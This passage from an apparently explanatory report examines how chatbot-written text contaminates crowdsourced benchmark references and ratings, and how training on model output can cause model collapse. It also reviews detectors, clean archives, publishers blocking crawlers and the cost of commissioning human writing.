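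The 1 percent could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't have their histories from those services. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figure is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds. For crowd work that involves a lot of writing, Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to a third. Producing reference summaries or translations is that kind of work.

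Some estimates of model use rely on weaker signs, such as copying and pasting. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 31 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once, but very few of those on Prolific did so in a way that suggested they had used a model.

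### What this means for reference answers

A benchmark maker who hires writers through Prolific is much more likely to get human text than one who downloads recent web pages. But the average rate of chatbot use can mislead, because a few workers account for most of it. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers produced 64 percent of the assisted submissions. If a benchmark maker pays 20 people for 50 answers each and one of them delegates everything to a chatbot, 5 percent of the references are synthetic, while a different group of 20 might produce no synthetic references.

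Workers have little financial reason to stop using AI. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions, about the same rate as for unassisted ones. They also approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions they had ruled on in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

Xu and Malkin's results suggest how assisted answers might distort a reference. The flagged answers to one question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and were more similar to each other in meaning. Of the flagged answers, 11 percent asked drone operators to delete personal data, compared with 30 percent of the others. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so some of the difference may be due to the workers on each platform rather than to model use.

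Human authorship doesn't guarantee a good answer. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a November 2024 Pew poll of 11,114 people who had volunteered for online surveys. Mercer classified 1 percent of the written answers as probably AI-generated, though he may have missed subtler ones. Ten percent of the respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station.

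### What this means for ratings

In many evaluations, people choose the better of two texts, as they did when Pillutla and colleagues validated MAUVE. These choices contain no prose for a detector to examine, and Prolific's detector for model-written answers checks only open questions. Among the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53 percent involved help with a choice, a rating or an exact answer. In 55 percent, ChatGPT supplied personal or subjective content, such as an attitude or a preference.

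Suppose people prefer the human text to the model's in 60 percent of comparisons, but a chatbot prefers it in only 20 percent. If chatbots supply 1 percent of the ratings, the human text wins 59.6 percent of comparisons, so the error hardly matters. If they supply 10 percent, it wins 56 percent. If they supplied 41 percent, the share of MTurk respondents who failed Zhang and colleagues' tests, the human text would win only 44 percent, and the model would wrongly rank above the human writers.

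Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete online surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 among MTurk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. When respondents who had failed an AI test were excluded, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. People who use AI for surveys may sincerely find it acceptable, so this doesn't prove that the more permissive opinion came from agents. If they do find it acceptable, excluding them also removes a real human view.

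Assistance can also hide differences between experimental groups. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which 10 percent assistance reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. Contamination shrinks a measured distance by the same factor, (1 − e). Another simulation they cite projected an inflated result, so researchers can't assume assistance always shrinks the measured effect.

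### Tests that don't need human text

A coding test runs a model's program on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. A mathematics test can compare the final answer with a known one, or have a proof checker verify every step. Neither needs a sample of human writing. A program that sorts a list correctly passes whether or not its comments sound like a person's, and synthetic text on the web doesn't change which answer is correct.

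These tests also avoid the conflict between recent and clean text. A model may have memorised the solutions to old problems, but the tester can write new ones the day before the test, or have a model write them, because the test only needs correct answers. If a model writes the answers too and nobody checks them, the answer key may contain errors that similar models also make, and those models would get credit for them.

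Many evaluations depend partly on human text. A model could supply the accurate references that a translation test needs, but BLEU also rewards a system for choosing the same words as the reference. Scoring answers to factual questions requires only a correct key, but scoring their style requires human judges or human examples. Correctness scores can't replace style scores, because a model may solve every problem in a test and still write nothing like a person.

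## Training on model output

Synthetic text in a human reference distorts any comparison a tool makes with that reference. Language models can also train on synthetic text, and if people publish those models' output, the next models can train on that too. This can make models lose accuracy and rare content, which researchers call model collapse. Small experiments reliably produce it when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Developers don't train large models that way, and researchers disagree about how much risk remains when the training data still includes human text.

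### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest case uses numbers instead of language. It starts with n numbers drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1. Each round fits a new normal distribution to the current numbers, then draws n new numbers from it. The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the sample as probable as possible, takes the sample's average as its mean and the average squared distance from that mean as its variance.

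This fit slightly underestimates the variance, because the sampled numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n) times the variance of the distribution that produced the sample, so after t rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round loses 1 percent of the variance on average, leaving about 37 percent after 100 rounds. Most runs lose more than this. The median run keeps only about 13 percent, but a few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise the average. The mean also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the current mean and becomes the mean for the next round.

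Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias in the variance estimate. The expected variance then stays at 1 in every round, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analyses the same process as a random walk. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor were equally often 1.5 and 0.5, one of each would multiply the variance by 0.75, so the variance would shrink in a typical run, while a few runs with large variances would keep the average at 1.

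Larger samples slow the decline, since each round removes about 1/n of the expected variance, where n is the sample size. If the sample grows from 100 to 200, 300 and so on, about 95 percent of the expected variance remains after 100 rounds with the maximum-likelihood fit. The expected variance still falls toward zero eventually, because the sum 1/100 + 1/200 + 1/300 + … grows without limit. Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, cite a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that all-synthetic samples have to grow faster than this to prevent collapse.

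### Why rare cases disappear first

Suppose that people use a certain phrase once in 10,000 sentences. A random sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. If the next model copies the frequencies in its sample, it will then never produce the phrase, and no later model trained only on its output can recover it. A phrase that occurs 100 times in the sample is safe for now, but its frequency can drift downwards over many rounds. If each round draws 10,000 new sentences, these are the chances that a phrase has disappeared:

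| Original frequency | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 14% |

In this simple setting, only one item eventually remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

Besides copying frequencies, real language models give some probability to phrases they have never seen, which protects rare phrases but also introduces mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues therefore consider two sources of error besides the finite sample: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model. They call the loss of rare content early collapse. In late collapse, the model settles on a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often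 with much less variety.

Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that generating text at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model favour likely words more strongly, removes rare content from the output. The next model then trains on less varied text than its predecessor could have written.

### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output with OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each one. These continuations formed a synthetic dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset and used its output to train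 the one after it, continuing to the ninth generation. They repeated the whole process five times.

When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text, their models lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must be the size of the increase in perplexity, since the first model already had a perplexity of 34 and the graph of the results reaches 60. In other runs, they mixed a random tenth of the original data into each generation's training. They describe the damage there as minor, and the graph for those runs only covers 32 to 42. The comparison is not quite clean, because the models trained with original data also made ten passes through their training data instead of five.

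One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a confused but relevant passage about Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. To rule out repetition as the cause, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves, but this made the later models worse.

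The later models produced more text that was highly predictable to the first model, but also some text so strange that the first model would almost never have written it. A perplexity filter that kept the most predictable text could remove the strange errors, but it would keep text that had lost its rare content.

Collapse was probably faster in the experiment than it would be in ordinary use. The models generated text by beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, so rare wording vanished faster than it would have with random sampling. In the runs with the worst damage, every generation also discarded all earlier data, which is a more important difference from ordinary use.

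### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that text on the internet accumulates. Their experiments compare what happens when each round's new synthetic data replaces the previous data and when it is added to everything collected so far.

They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

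| Model | First model | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, at a low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | Not reported |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | Not reported |

When new synthetic text replaced the earlier training data each round, the small GPT-2 model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 in ten rounds. When the synthetic text was added to the earlier data instead, every later model did slightly better than the first, although three quarters of the fourth model's training data was synthetic.

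The improvement doesn't show that the synthetic stories taught the models anything new. Each model went through its whole dataset once, so larger datasets also meant more training. More training alone can help a lot. When the researchers used a fifth of the stories, three passes instead of one lowered the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99. They also tried replacing the data each round with a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The small GPT-2 model's loss in the fourth round was then 2.18, so dataset size explains only part of the difference between replacing and accumulating.

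The "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories. This makes little difference to the comparison, which requires only a fixed starting distribution. But simple stories for small children contain few rare facts or unusual styles, the kind of content that should disappear first, so the experiment is a weak test of that loss.

In a test on photographs of faces, the error rose even when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when data was replaced. The generated faces also seemed to lose details such as glasses. The average error can therefore stay bounded while uncommon features disappear.

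### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove their result for linear regression, which estimates how an output depends on several inputs. A simple average shows the mechanism. Suppose that someone measures a batch of people's heights and the average misses the true value by e₁. They generate a synthetic batch around that estimate, and its average misses the estimate by a further e₂. The two batches combined are off by e₁ + e₂/2. A third batch, generated from the combined estimate, brings the error to

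e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

When each new batch is added to the earlier data, it makes up a smaller share of the total, so its error has less effect. If the errors are independent and have the same typical size, their expected squares add, and the expected squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first estimate. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If each batch replaces the earlier data instead, the errors add at full size, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

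The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's. The last column assumes that all the accumulated data had been human:

| Round | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to earlier data | As much data, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | About 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | About 0.01 |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the first batch's error, e₁, never shrinks. After 100 rounds, the dataset is a hundred times as large, yet it gives a worse estimate than the first batch alone. If all the data had been human, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its initial value.

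### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, looked at what happens when the total amount of data keeps growing but a fixed share of it is synthetic. They needed only one round of training to find a problem. For linear regression with plenty of data, the error is approximately

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of examples, d the number of quantities to estimate, σ² the noise in the data and p the synthetic share. The last term, c², is the squared distance between the relationship in the synthetic data and the true one. More data reduces σ²d/n towards zero but leaves p²c² untouched. The p² arises because a share p of synthetic data pulls the estimate a fraction p of the way towards the wrong answer, and the error is squared.

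With σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the errors are roughly:

| Synthetic share | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 25% | 0.07 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Even a tiny share of synthetic data can cause what Dohmatob and colleagues call strong model collapse, in which larger training sets stop improving the model but don't make it worse. If 1 percent of the data is synthetic, it makes no visible difference at 10,000 examples, but at 100 million the error is about a hundred times larger than it would have been without it.

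Researchers trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic versions of them. With even moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but their language experiments did not show this. They did find plateaus in small networks that classified handwritten digits.

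Their definition of synthetic data covers any data whose distribution differs from the one on which they test the model, whoever produced it. By this definition, human writing from 2010 would contaminate a model meant to predict human writing from 2026, and forum posts would contaminate a model of encyclopaedia articles. Web corpora have always contained such mixtures. The result therefore describes the harm from training on data from the wrong distribution, of which model output is one example.

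### Why the two results seem to conflict

Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if its error keeps growing from round to round. Dohmatob and colleagues say that it has collapsed if more data stops reducing its error. In the regression with accumulating data, the error levels off at 1.64 times the original instead of falling, so the model has collapsed by the second definition but not the first.

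The two papers also make different assumptions about how bad the synthetic data is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generate it from a model fitted to the human data, so c² starts out no larger than that model's error. If the first batch of human data was large, the lasting damage is small. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while the dataset grows, as if the source of the synthetic data never improved.

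Neither assumption describes the web exactly. Newer models write better than older ones, but much web text comes from chatbots trained to follow instructions, which people use to write product descriptions and advice articles. This text can improve by ordinary standards without getting closer to the distribution of human web pages. For a model of human writing, c² could therefore stay large even as chatbots become more capable.

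### How much fresh human text is enough?

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study a case in which new human text keeps arriving. Their theoretical model estimates the probability of each possible next word from counts. In each round, it receives a sample that mixes fresh human text with output from the previous model, and nobody tells it which is which. If the sample size and the synthetic share s stay fixed, and the sample is large, the error settles at about

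1/(1 − s²)

times the first model's error:

| Synthetic share of each sample | Long-run error relative to the first model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.07 |
| 33% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 5.3 |

With no human text, the formula no longer applies, and the error grows until it is multiplied by the number of items in the sample. Even a modest supply of fresh human text prevents this. If the samples also grow without limit from round to round and the human share stays above some fixed level, the error falls to zero.

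The apparent contradiction with strong model collapse arises because the synthetic text comes from a different source. Bakshi and Chakraborty take it from the latest model, which faithfully reproduces what it has learned. As the model improves, so does the synthetic text in the next sample, and c² shrinks along with the error. Their result would not apply to a web full of chatbot-style text that stays different from human writing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of human data are not enough, and treats the amount needed as an open question.

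Bakshi and Chakraborty also compared four regimes with a GPT-2-style model of about 16 million parameters. They used plot summaries of some 34,000 films from Wikipedia, held out 500 for testing, and trained a new model from scratch in each of ten rounds. The first model always received 1,000 human summaries:

| Training data in later rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| Only synthetic summaries, in growing numbers | Perplexity rose steeply |
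| The original summaries plus all synthetic ones so far | Little deterioration, no improvement |
| 1,000 new human summaries plus a growing number of synthetic ones | Little deterioration, no improvement |
| New human and synthetic summaries in a fixed ratio, both growing | Perplexity fell |

The paper gives the human share in the last regime as three quarters in one place and one quarter in another. Three quarters is more plausible, because at one quarter this regime would have had fewer new human summaries than the third regime in every round, with the same total number of summaries, but still done better. At three quarters, it would have had 900 new human summaries in the first later round and 2,250 in the tenth.

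The successful regime also had the most new human text in nearly every round, which may explain its success. The experiment shows that a model can keep improving when a quarter of its data is synthetic, but not that the synthetic data helped, because Bakshi and Chakraborty did not train a model on the human summaries alone.

They also prove a limit on what synthetic data can do by itself. If the later data contain no information about human text beyond what was in the first sample, then for any estimate made from the later data, one can construct an estimate from the first sample that is at least as good. Keeping old human text prevents forgetting but adds no new information. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will extract all the information in the first sample, so more training on synthetic data can still help in practice.

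### Models that learn from each other

A crawl contains output from many models, not just the one a developer is about to retrain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first one's output. Human text is a source with no incoming arrows.

Researchers have found that a model's error stays under control over any number of training rounds if the model, and every model that influences it, learns directly or indirectly from a stable source. A model trained only on another model's output meets this condition if the other model keeps learning from human text. This is consistent with the success of distillation, in which developers train a small model on answers from a larger one.

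A model can collapse even with direct access to a stable source. Suppose model A trains only on its own output, round after round, and model B trains on both human text and A's output. A collapses, and B's error also grows because A's output keeps getting worse. Wu and colleagues define a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data, so B also counts as collapsed.

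The proofs cover linear regression and a broad class of other statistical estimates, and assume that all the models estimate the same distribution. On the web, most large models have some connection to human text, which suggests that errors won't grow without limit. But if a page copies a chatbot's answer and another chatbot summarises that page for a third site, the particular fact reported there may no longer trace back to any human source. The theory represents a model's connection to human text as a single path and doesn't track individual facts.

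Variety among the models may also matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), who found that relying on a few synthetic sources made a model more fragile than relying on many. If the synthetic text in a web crawl comes from dozens of models that write differently, training on it could therefore do less damage than in experiments where a model is trained on its own output.

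### Detectors and verifiers

If a developer could remove every synthetic page, model collapse would not occur. Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate how much an imperfect detector would help. If 75 percent of the text is human and the detector wrongly flags 4.5 percent of that human text, catching 72.5 percent of the synthetic text would raise the human share to 91 percent after filtering, and catching 93 percent would raise it to 98 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a quality classifier that passes human and synthetic pages at different rates.

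The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent of a text's content. Real detectors wrongly flag particular kinds of human writing, such as famous passages and stock phrases, so filtering would change the human part of the corpus too. It could also remove some of the rare writing it was meant to protect, if the detector was trained on few examples of it.

As synthetic text comes closer to human writing, it gets harder to detect but also does less harm to models trained on it. In these theories, text from exactly the same distribution as human writing would do no harm. Text that differs slightly is the difficult case, because a model trained on billions of documents learns a difference that a detector may miss in a single one.

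A verifier checks whether an output is correct, regardless of who or what produced it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 computer programs, of which 300 work. If tests accept 95 percent of the working programs and 5 percent of the others, 285 working programs and 35 faulty ones remain. The share that works rises from 30 to 89 percent because the tests add information that the model's output alone did not contain. The next model can therefore learn from better examples than its predecessor usually produced.

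Testing generated programs for correctness doesn't guarantee variety, because unusual solutions can disappear if nearly all the accepted programs solve a problem in the same way. Most prose has no comparable test. The nearest substitute is a quality classifier, but it may reward a polished style whether or not a page is accurate.

Han and colleagues propose training a filter that pulls each new model back towards the right answer. In theory, this prevents collapse even if the sample size never grows. But they train the filter on examples labelled good or bad and measure its success against an estimate made from the good ones, so they need a trustworthy reference before they can start. Their experiments also use numbers from a normal distribution instead of text. Bakshi and Chakraborty write that researchers have not yet thoroughly evaluated filtering and curation as remedies.

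People also select model output informally. Someone who generates five versions of an article will usually publish the best one. Bakshi and Chakraborty suggest that such selection could reduce the influence of weak models without anyone planning it. But people choose what suits their purpose, which may not include the rare content that disappears with repeated training.

The proposed remedies differ in whether a developer has to know which text is human:

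| Remedy | Does it require telling human from synthetic text? |
|---|---|
| Keep all earlier data | No, if the earliest data is known to be human |
| Use ever larger samples | No |
| Keep adding fresh human text | Not during training, but the developer has to make sure that enough of it is human |
| Give synthetic text less weight | Yes |
| Remove synthetic text with a detector or watermark | Yes |
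| Keep only output that passes a test of correctness | No, but it requires a reliable test |
| Change the training method to limit overfitting | No |

Dohmatob and colleagues found that weighting solves strong collapse only if the weight of the synthetic data falls towards zero as the dataset grows. That amounts to discarding the synthetic data, which a developer must first identify. *SynthSentry* (2026) makes a related criticism, that earlier research describes how collapse unfolds but offers no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus.

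### What this implies for models trained on recent crawls

The experiments with the worst results don't resemble how developers build large models. Developers can keep old crawls, and people still write most new pages. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3, which looks more like adding to old data than replacing it. Only a few generations of models have appeared since ChatGPT, and the early ones trained on crawls with little synthetic text. A runaway decline into nonsense is therefore unlikely as long as developers keep using human text.

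A lasting bias toward synthetic text is more plausible. About a third of English pages in recent crawls are synthetic. If a model learned the distribution of all the English pages in these crawls perfectly, about a third of the pages it generated would resemble chatbot output. More data from the same crawl would help the model reproduce this mixture more accurately, but wouldn't bring it closer to human writing. Synthetic pages could help or hurt the model's knowledge of rare facts, because some repeat obscure information accurately, while others leave it out or get it wrong.

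Language models have kept improving while synthetic text has spread across the web. This is strong evidence against the simplest prediction, that any substantial contamination would soon ruin new models. In Hugging Face's comparison of web crawls up to April 2024, small models trained on the newest crawls did well, which is further evidence against this prediction.

The success of models trained on crawls that contain synthetic pages is weak evidence that those pages are harmless. Developers have also increased computing power, improved their training methods and filtered their data more carefully. Any of these changes could outweigh a moderate loss from contamination. If filters removed the worst synthetic pages, the models' success would be little evidence of how the unfiltered pages would have affected them.

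Developers also train on synthetic data deliberately, which makes the comparison even harder. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), for example, describes Nvidia's framework for generating such data. A model may improve because of the synthetic text its developers chose and get slightly worse because of the synthetic text they collected by accident, but its overall score shows only the net effect.

The usual evaluations may also miss early collapse. A model can get better at mathematics and programming, where tests can verify its training examples, while losing uncommon dialects, minor historical details or unusual ways of telling a story. Average perplexity would hardly change, because rare content contributes little to the average.

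A more direct experiment would train three models of the same size on a recent crawl. The first would use a random sample of all pages, the second only pages that a good detector had classified as human, and the third a mixture of human and flagged pages with the same topics and lengths as the second sample. Each model would train on the same number of tokens and be tested on unpublished human writing, with separate scores for rare facts and styles. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show whether the damage grows with more data, as strong collapse predicts. No such experiment on large models and recent crawls seems to have been published, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

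## Ways to keep or rebuild a clean reference

Most remedies for model collapse require some text known to be written by people, as do tools that compare other text with human writing. Developers can take this text from archives made before 2022, pay people to write it, or filter out synthetic text that carries identifying marks. Archives avoid contamination but go out of date. Newly commissioned writing can be clean and current, but it is too expensive to collect in more than small samples. Filtering by these marks could clean recent text in bulk if most models added them and they survived publication.

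### Old text and old steel

Steelmaking uses large volumes of air, and after the nuclear explosions of 1945 that air carried radioactive particles into the metal. An instrument that is itself radioactive can't measure faint radiation, so scientists salvaged older steel, most notably from sunken ships. Lab News' *Lab Babble* compares ChatGPT's release in 2022 to the first bomb. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) reports that the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald made the comparison in a post on December 5, 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, and associates it with John Graham-Cumming, a board member of the internet company Cloudflare. The paper urges publishers to preserve their old collections now, before anyone knows all the uses they will have.

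Old text has one advantage over old steel because copying doesn't use it up. In other ways the comparison is too hopeful. As Lab News points out, modern steelmaking produces clean metal again, whereas synthetic pages stay on the web until somebody deletes them, and people keep adding more. Text from 2021 also gets further from current writing every year, while steel from 1940 still works as well as ever in a Geiger counter.

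The models in CCNet's perplexity filter date from 2019, so their training data doesn't include the word "Covid-19". They will tend to give a well-written page about the pandemic a higher perplexity than an equally good page about influenza, and the filter may put it in a lower-quality band. A word-frequency table that ends in 2021 also lacks every product, politician and slang term that has appeared since.

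No one can go back and collect more pages from 2019. A live page with an old date may have changed since, as DeGenTWeb found on sites that had switched to model output, so only a copy captured at the time is good evidence. Many pages have no such copy. The Internet Archive cites a Pew study in which about a quarter of pages sampled from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared. The Archive's collection of saved pages, the Wayback Machine, held roughly 15 percent of the vanished pages. If both figures describe the same sample, about a fifth of the sampled pages are lost.

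The gaps are worst in languages with little text online. Old archives in these languages may be small, and much of their text may be machine-translated, as Thompson and colleagues inferred.

### Publishers that block or delete

Some publishers now restrict archives because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archives. They mostly use robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site wants to keep out. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Common Crawl has promised to obey it.

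Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, found that 241 news sites disallowed at least one Internet Archive crawler in January 2026. In May, 382 did, and 342 of those were local. The difference overstates the growth because by May they had added crawler names to their search and checked more sites by hand. They also counted one crawler name that the Wayback Machine's director says the service doesn't use. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reports that *The New York Times* began what the director calls a "hard block" in late 2025. Reddit also barred the Wayback Machine in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

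The publishers' fear has some basis, since a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis cited by The Next Web found Internet Archive data in major training datasets. But no publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and the Archive limits bulk downloads. The digital-rights group EFF argues that publishers who block the Archive are destroying a historical record over a dispute that libraries didn't start.

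News sites block Common Crawl more often than they block the Internet Archive. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, surveyed about 500 publishers for *AI preferences and opt-out signals* and found that 41.3 percent disallowed Common Crawl's crawler, while 10.6 percent disallowed the Archive's main one. Press Gazette found that only nine of the 50 biggest news sites permitted Common Crawl's crawler. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 9.5 percent of websites in general disallow it.

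*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. It found that 60.0 percent of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. A crawl that obeys robots.txt therefore loses a larger share of professional journalism than of fabricated stories.

When news publishers block crawlers, the synthetic share of a crawl probably rises only slightly. Suppose that news makes up 10 percent of pages and is 9 percent synthetic, while the other pages are 25 percent synthetic. The whole crawl is then 23.4 percent synthetic. If blocking removes 41 percent of the news pages, the figure rises to 24.0 percent. The effect on a particular tool could be much greater. A developer who needs current news prose for a word-frequency table or a detector's threshold would have about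 two fifths less of it, and what remained would come from publishers that don't block crawlers.

Blocking prevents new captures and may restrict access to old ones, but the old copies still exist. Deleting them would directly reduce the supply of clean text. In its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), the trade association News/Media Alliance asks for archived articles to be removed whenever a publisher requests it, and complains that some members had asked more than two and a half years earlier without result. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that a second trade body, Digital Content Next, made a similar demand in June. Responding to earlier criticism, Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, said that the foundation starts removals promptly but that the work is complex and still going on.

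If the publishers succeed, the crawls from before 2022 will lose some of their most carefully edited human prose. Visokay and colleagues used those crawls to measure their detectors' false-positive rates, and later researchers would have to measure them again on a different mix of pages. Many publishers have their own archives and could license them, so the text would often still be available but expensive. But those archives have gaps. According to the Internet Archive, the Wayback Machine's director recalls a senior researcher at *The New York Times* saying that the Wayback Machine held material the newspaper could no longer find in its own files. Local newspapers that have closed may have no archive to license.

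### What fifteen clean documents can do

Even a small clean sample can be useful. *SynthSentry*, released in September 2026, uses one to judge whether a whole corpus contains synthetic text. It needs no examples of synthetic text and no access to the models that might have generated it.

The program computes three statistics for each document. The first is lexical diversity, roughly the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The second is how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from the most common to the least common. The third is how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the document is. The developers expect synthetic text to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare sequences, and they expect the models to disagree less about it.

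Averaging each statistic over a corpus C, after leaving out the most extreme documents, gives a list of three numbers, f(C). The reference sample supplies the usual values, μ, and a table Σ of how the statistics vary and move together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance

s(C) = √[(f(C) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(C) − μ)]

If the statistics were uncorrelated, this would be an ordinary distance measured in standard deviations. A corpus that was off by 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations would score √(4 + 1 + 4), or 3. The table Σ corrects for correlations between the statistics. If two statistics have a correlation of 0.8 and both are 2 standard deviations too low, they largely repeat the same information, so the score is 2.1 instead of 2.8. If one were 2 too low and the other 2 too high, which is rare in clean text, the score would be 6.3.

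The developers chose the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate. They first set it using the same 15 documents they had used to estimate μ and Σ. With a target of 5 percent, this threshold wrongly flagged 21.1 percent of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents. They then set it using a separate pool of 100 clean documents, and at the same target the rate fell to between 4.4 and 6.7 percent across six kinds of text. With a target of 1 percent, the rates were between 0 and 2.2 percent.

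These figures show that the method for setting the threshold works, but they provide little evidence about human prose. Each rate comes from three rounds of 30 documents, so 4.4 and 6.7 percent correspond to four and six false flags in 90 tests. Apart from source code, the "human" documents came from templates the developers wrote. The developers also replaced the three language models with a simpler calculation in this test.

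The tests for catching synthetic text were just as small. In one, the developers mixed repetitive templates with ordinary sentences in known proportions. The full score ranked the resulting corpora mostly correctly (correlation 0.930), but lexical diversity alone did better (0.969). In another, they compared 12 clean documents with 12 from a 135-million-parameter chat model. A random synthetic document scored higher than a random clean one about 93 percent of the time. Today's leading chatbots write far more varied prose than the templates or the small model.

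The developers also fine-tuned a small model on a corpus that was 70 percent contaminated and contained eight invented facts. The model recalled all eight when the contamination came from templates, and seven when it came from a language model. Removing the most suspicious text did not improve recall, and removing three quarters of the corpus deleted some of the facts. The contamination therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy that filtering could repair, but this is weak evidence that contamination is harmless, because the corpus was so small that the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it.

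A larger problem is that the score measures any difference from old text, whatever its cause. Suppose people's vocabulary has shifted since 2021 by a tenth of the usual variation between documents. Nobody would notice this in one document. But the average of 10,000 independent documents varies only a hundredth as much as single documents, so the shift would put a corpus of that size 10 standard deviations from the reference. A threshold set on old samples of the same size would flag the corpus as contaminated even if people had written every word. An outdated clean sample can therefore do more harm when the corpus is large.

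### Paying people to write

Only new human writing can show how people write now. Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers a dollar for about 100 words in 2023. At that rate of one cent per word, and assuming documents of 300 words, these are the approximate costs before any checking:

| Purpose | Text needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 1% | 300 documents, none flagged | $900 |
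| Show that it is below 0.1% | 3,000 documents, none flagged | $9,000 |
| Supply a human sample for MAUVE | 5,000 documents | $15,000 |
| Estimate the frequency of a word that occurs five times per million, with a standard error of 10% | 20 million words | $200,000 |
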